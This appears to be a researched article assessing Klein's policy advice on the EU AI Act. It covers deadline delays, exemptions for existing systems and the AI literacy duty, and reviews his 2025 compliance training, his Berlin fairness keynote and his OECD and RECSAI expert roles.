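Klein and his colleagues often supported ideas already under negotiation, and the rule on existing systems came from the Commission's own proposal. Matches between their advice and the law are therefore not evidence that they influenced it.

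They wanted later deadlines because the technical standards, the official guidance and many of the national authorities were not ready. They preferred fixed dates to starting the duties once standards were available, because companies would not have known when that would be. The EU gave much the same reasons for the delay. The delay disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. For example, someone whose job application is sorted by software must wait 16 months longer for the high-risk requirements to apply, including the checks for bias. Setting a fixed date also doesn't ensure that the standards will be ready by then, and they were not ready for the original date.

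The Institute's team argued that companies would get the code of practice only weeks before the transparency duties began, and that the Commission had not yet defined "deepfake" in its guidelines. The EU gave extra time only to providers with existing systems. AKOS points out that the postponement does not cover those who publish deepfakes.

The exemption for existing systems lets a provider keep selling a system without new certification if the first unit was sold before the deadline. Klein and colleagues reasoned that such products had already been shown to protect health and safety. This argument is good for medical devices, which have gone through safety checks, but weak for software that sorts job applications, which usually has not. Under the later deadlines, a recruitment program first sold in November 2027 can stay on the market indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements,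 as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The proposal to inform deployers was the most original of the five. A provider that uses the exception for harmless Annex III systems decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and Klein and his colleagues worried that some providers would get this wrong. An employer that could read the provider's reasoning before buying a system could more easily spot a mistake and avoid taking on high-risk duties by accident. But Klein and his colleagues wanted this to replace registration in the EU database, which they estimated would cost a provider more than €100 per system. That is a small saving, and job applicants and regulators would not see an explanation sent only to customers. A law could require both the explanation and registration. The EU kept registration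 because it considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

They criticised vague promises of proportionate treatment for small companies as "simplification-washing", since a startup could not tell which parts of the quality management duty it could skip. The law now allows all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises to use a simplified quality management system, where previously only the very smallest could. But it leaves the Commission to explain later which parts they may simplify, so startups still cannot tell what they could skip.

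The AI literacy duty had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Klein and his colleagues wrote that it had created a "partially fraudulent market" of overpriced courses and box-ticking programmes, though they gave no figures. Their first option was to delete the duty. They argued that companies would learn more if their aim was to innovate, and that the high-risk and transparency rules would force staff to learn what they needed anyway. But almost half of the companies classified in Klein's own startup study had no high-risk or transparency obligations. The March paper relies on data protection, product safety and liability law to make such companies careful.

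Their second option was to keep the duty but rule out fines for lack of training alone. The EU chose a different compromise, under which companies must still take measures to support AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The new article does not mention fines, and member states can still set penalties for any infringement of the Act.

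## Training, talks and expert groups

On 22 July 2025, Klein gave an online introduction to the AI Act for the Chamber of Commerce and Industry for Munich and Upper Bavaria. He taught companies how to meet the AI literacy duty, which he advised the EU to abolish eight months later. His slides, *AI Act Kompakt* (2025), show in detail how he explains the law, but they don't include what he added aloud.

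Klein began with the Institute, which is not a law firm and gives no legal advice. According to one slide, the KI-Stiftung Heilbronn provides all the Institute's funding. This presumably excludes Bavaria's money for the Accelerator, which he introduced two slides later.

### How the training explains the law

The three parts of the training covered why the EU regulates AI, how it does so, and when each duty starts. In the first part, Klein compared AI with ordinary software. AI developers work more with data than with code, proceed by experiment, evaluate models rather than testing them in the usual way, and retrain them instead of issuing updates. This creates problems that ordinary software has to a lesser degree, such as biased data and results that are hard to explain or audit.

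He then presented the Act as a product safety law based on precaution. It regulates a system's intended purpose rather than its technology, except for general-purpose models. He also wrote that it applies in exactly the same way to every sector. This is too strong, because the Act largely exempts the products in Section B of Annex I, including aircraft, cars and railways, as he showed on a later slide.

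Klein taught the risk classes mainly through examples. His examples of banned practices included predicting who will commit a crime tomorrow and using emotion recognition to check whether employees are happy at work. His high-risk examples were software that screens CVs, software that scores loan applicants, and a system that controls central safety functions in telecoms data centres. He called the two routes into the high-risk class "AI in the product" (Annex I) and "AI in society" (Annex III).

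Klein's examples of low-risk uses included a camera that spots burnt biscuits. He wrote that such uses are subject only to voluntary practices, but the AI literacy duty, which he explained later in the same session, applied to them too.

### Two examples from a building site

The first worked example is software that allocates workers, machines and materials on a building site to avoid bottlenecks. Because it assigns work to people, it may fall under the employment heading of Annex III. Klein suggested designing the software so that it only recommends an allocation, which a person has to check and approve. It would then be doing preparatory work, one of four grounds for the exception from the high-risk class. The others are performing narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, and spotting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.

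The example shows companies that their risk class can depend on design choices they still control. But the approval has to be genuine. If a busy site manager accepts every suggestion, the software is in practice making the decision. The slide also doesn't mention that the exception never covers an Annex III system that profiles individual people, which is always high-risk.

The Commission's later draft guidelines distinguish between neutral criteria and personal behaviour. Under that distinction, a scheduler that uses only availability may not need Klein's redesign, and the redesign would probably not be enough for one that ranks workers by their past behaviour.

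The second example is a chatbot that guides construction workers through their tasks. It interacts with people and generates content, so its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI and must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Klein distinguished these duties from the transparency obligations of deployers, who must tell people about emotion recognition and disclose deepfakes.

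### Finding the company's role

After the risk classes, Klein discussed the company's role under the question "Who are you?" He stressed that a company can be both provider and deployer.

He used a bank's credit scoring to show how the roles fit together. A large technology company makes a general-purpose model, an IT company builds credit scoring software on it, the bank uses the software, and a loan applicant receives the decision. The technology company has duties regardless of what others do with its model. It has more duties if the model poses a "systemic risk", which is the case if training passes a threshold of 10^25 computing operations or if the Commission decides so. The bank is the deployer, and the IT company is the provider of a high-risk system because its software is meant for credit scoring. The provider must meet seven sets of technical requirements, from risk management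 and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity.

The AI Act is only one of the laws that apply to such a chain. Klein called these laws a "legislative lasagne", with layers for general laws such as data protection, sector rules, digital economy laws and the AI Act. He and Liebl had already appeared on a podcast episode called *The legeslative lasagne*, spelled that way, in the week before the European Parliament was due to take its position on the draft. According to the show notes, they talked about politics, regulation, large language models and their risk classification database.

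### Deadlines and first steps

Near the start of the training, Klein showed a slide stating that there would be no postponement of the deadlines. This was the Commission's position that month, but it did not last. The EU institutions reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to a webinar by the lawyers Anderl and Ciarnau (2026). Anyone using the slides today needs to correct at least these points:

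| Subject | Klein's slides, July 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | In Section A of Annex I | No longer in Section A |
| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
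| AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |

Klein also told companies to expect, after the summer break, a draft German law naming the national authority. A timeline by Taylor Wessing (2025) dates the draft's publication to 12 September 2025. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at European University Viadrina, told the Science Media Center that the draft was meant to give companies a one-stop shop at the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. He thought this was a reasonable idea.

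The practical advice came at the end, under the literacy duty. The Act did not define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, and there were no established best practices, so Klein told companies to work out their training needs from four questions:

1. Which AI systems does the company use?
2. Which risk class does each one fall into?
3. Which employees or customers deal with them?
4. Is the company the provider or the deployer?

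Klein told them to document the training they then gave. The advice remains useful now that the strict version of the duty is gone, because a company needs the same inventory to find out whether it has any high-risk or transparency duties.

Klein wrote on his AI literacy slide that Article 4 creates no direct obligation and becomes relevant when AI causes harm, through the general duty of care. This is confusing because the text he quoted on the same slide required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were competent. He may have meant that the article has no fine of its own.

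For further help, Klein recommended the Institute's "AI Act Compliance Journey", a chart of the whole compliance process, as well as its Risk Classification Database and an online compliance checker. The database fits poorly with the training because its classifications do not account for the exception Klein had just taught. A building firm that looked up a scheduler like the one in his example could find it listed as high-risk without learning that a different design might change the classification.

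### The Berlin keynote on fairness

The training mostly covered what companies must do. In his keynote at the Berlin conference on corporate digital responsibility on 14 November 2024, Klein gave more attention to the people affected by AI decisions. He argued that whether AI makes decisions fairer depends on how people use it in a particular setting. He contrasted an algorithm for allocating nursery places, which its promoters considered fairer and more transparent than the previous method, with a national system for allocating university places. Plaintiffs feared that the university system discriminated against students who were poorer or came from the suburbs.

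He also traced unfairness to the underlying models. He cited Atari and colleagues, who had found that GPT's answers about values and politics leaned strongly towards those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A company that builds on such a model can inherit the bias, so Klein wanted providers and deployers to reduce it at every stage.

The bank appears here too. A customer has an odd feeling about the response to her loan application and asks the adviser how the software arrived at her score. The adviser can answer only if the software's provider has explained it to the bank, and the provider in turn needs information from whoever made the underlying model. Klein went through the chain and listed what was new for each group and what was still unclear:

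| Group | New under the AI Act | Open in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Rights to an explanation and to complain to an authority | Who counts as affected, how they learn of their rights, which authority to contact |
| Deployers | Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights for certain high-risk systems | A suitable method, training for human overseers, experience in recognising reportable incidents |
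| Providers of high-risk systems | Risk management that covers fundamental rights, rules on training data | Technical standards, ways to measure risks to fundamental rights |
| Makers of general-purpose models | Documentation for companies that build on the model | The code of practice, the response of mostly American firms, contracts along the chain |

Some of these gaps have closed. The code of practice came out in July 2025, and Klein noted in the Munich training that Anthropic was signing it and Meta was not. He expected the standards in the second half of 2025, but most are still missing. The hardest gap to close may be how to measure risks to fundamental rights, because a standard can specify how to test for unequal treatment but not how much of it a society should accept.

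In one summary, Klein wrote that training data must be "error-free and complete", which was the wording of the 2021 draft. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", a much easier standard for a small company with imperfect data to meet.

He ended by advising his audience to help shape the standards and the national rules, experiment with a safety net, and learn from one another. His concern about information along the chain came up again in the March 2026 proposal that providers explain their self-classification to prospective deployers.

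### Other appearances

Klein regularly gives workshops to companies, startups, politicians, lawyers and researchers, according to the appliedAI Institute. For several public events, the published material shows only that an organiser invited him.

The most prominent event was the Global Partnership on AI summit in Belgrade. Serbia's government hosted it with support from the OECD, according to the *GPAI Belgrade Declaration* (2024). The OECD's *Event Programme* (2024) lists Klein as a speaker on 4 December in the session "AI Regulation - what we learned so far?". Gabriele Mazzini of MIT gave the keynote, and the other speakers included Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a deputy minister from Kazakhstan. The programme describes the topic in general terms and does not record what the speakers said.

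Klein also discussed the Act with host Matthias Catón in episode 27 of Frankfurt School's *Business Diplomacy Today Podcast*. They recorded it on 29 January, probably in 2024, since the Act is described in the notes as "forthcoming" and Klein as Head of Trustworthy AI. They talked about whether the law would hold back innovation in the EU and how soon new technology might make it obsolete, but the notes don't include Klein's answers.

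An undated congress programme from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists Klein for a session on accelerating generative AI innovation in the EU under the Act. AIDAQ presents him as a speaker without naming a session or date. AIDAQ's *From AI Act to AI Operations* (2026), a listing for another speaker's talk, says its AI & Data Summit took place in Berlin on 22 and 23 September 2026. *A look back at the AI Act Implementation Day 2025* (2025), by the digital industry association Bitkom, names Klein as one of the Institute's two contacts for the event, which was held jointly with Bitkom. This suggests that he helped organise it, but not that he spoke.

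### OECD, GPAI and RECSAI

Klein's best-documented expert role is at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs a policy observatory on AI. The OECD lists him as a member of ONE AI, its network of AI experts, and of two groups within it, the Expert Group on AI Incidents and the Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability. Both subjects are close to his work. In the Berlin keynote, for example, he pointed out that deployers lacked experience in recognising the incidents they must report.

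The profile does not name any report he contributed to. It describes the AI Act as "upcoming", so it is old and is better evidence that he belonged to the groups then than that he still does. The OECD classes him under "Academia", although he was working at appliedAI, not a university.

Klein uses the abbreviation GPAI for both the Global Partnership on AI and general-purpose AI. In the Berlin slides he described himself as a member of the partnership, and the Institute and AIDAQ also describe him as one, but none of them names a working group or project. The summit programme gives only his job at the Institute, although it identifies another speaker, Bertrand Monthubert, as co-chair of the partnership's data governance group.

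The International Expert Consortium on the Regulation, Economics and Computer Science of AI (RECSAI) launched on 5 December 2023 in Frankfurt (Oder), on the evening of Philipp Hacker's inaugural lecture (European University Viadrina, *Inaugural Lecture Prof. Dr. Philipp Hacker / Launch of RECSAI*, 2023). The Dieter Schwarz Foundation funds it. Hacker's CV lists a grant from the foundation to set up the group and hold seven international conferences (*CV Philipp Hacker*, 2026).

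According to RECSAI's *International Expert Consortium on the Regulation, Economics and Computer Science of AI*, the consortium connects scholars from different fields and countries and coordinates policy advice, with large generative models as its first subject. Neither that description nor the launch programme mentions Klein. The evidence for his membership is the Institute's profile of him, which does not explain what he does there.

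According to an OECD speaker profile, Klein brings practical experience into rule-making at national, European and international level. The March 2026 paper on the Digital Omnibus is a clear example at European level. The profile gives no example at international level.
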